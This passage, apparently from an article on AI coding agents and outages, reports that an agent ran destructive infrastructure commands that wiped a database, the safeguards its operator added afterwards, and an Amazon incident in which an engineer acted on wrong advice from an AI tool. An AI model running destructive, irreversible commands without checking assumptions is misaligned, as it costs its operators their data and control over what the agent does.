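Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands, and now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also added deletion protection and backups outside Terraform's control. These safeguards limit the damage from a mistake, which matters because no agent will check every assumption. He was lucky that Amazon found a hidden copy of the database and restored it within about a day.

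Amazon's online shop had a related problem, reported in March 2026, though in that case a person took the final step. Amazon says an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Reading an outdated page causes no error, so the tool would have had to check the page's date or compare it with the live system to detect the problem. The wider role of AI in the shop's outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in several incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools, and that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.
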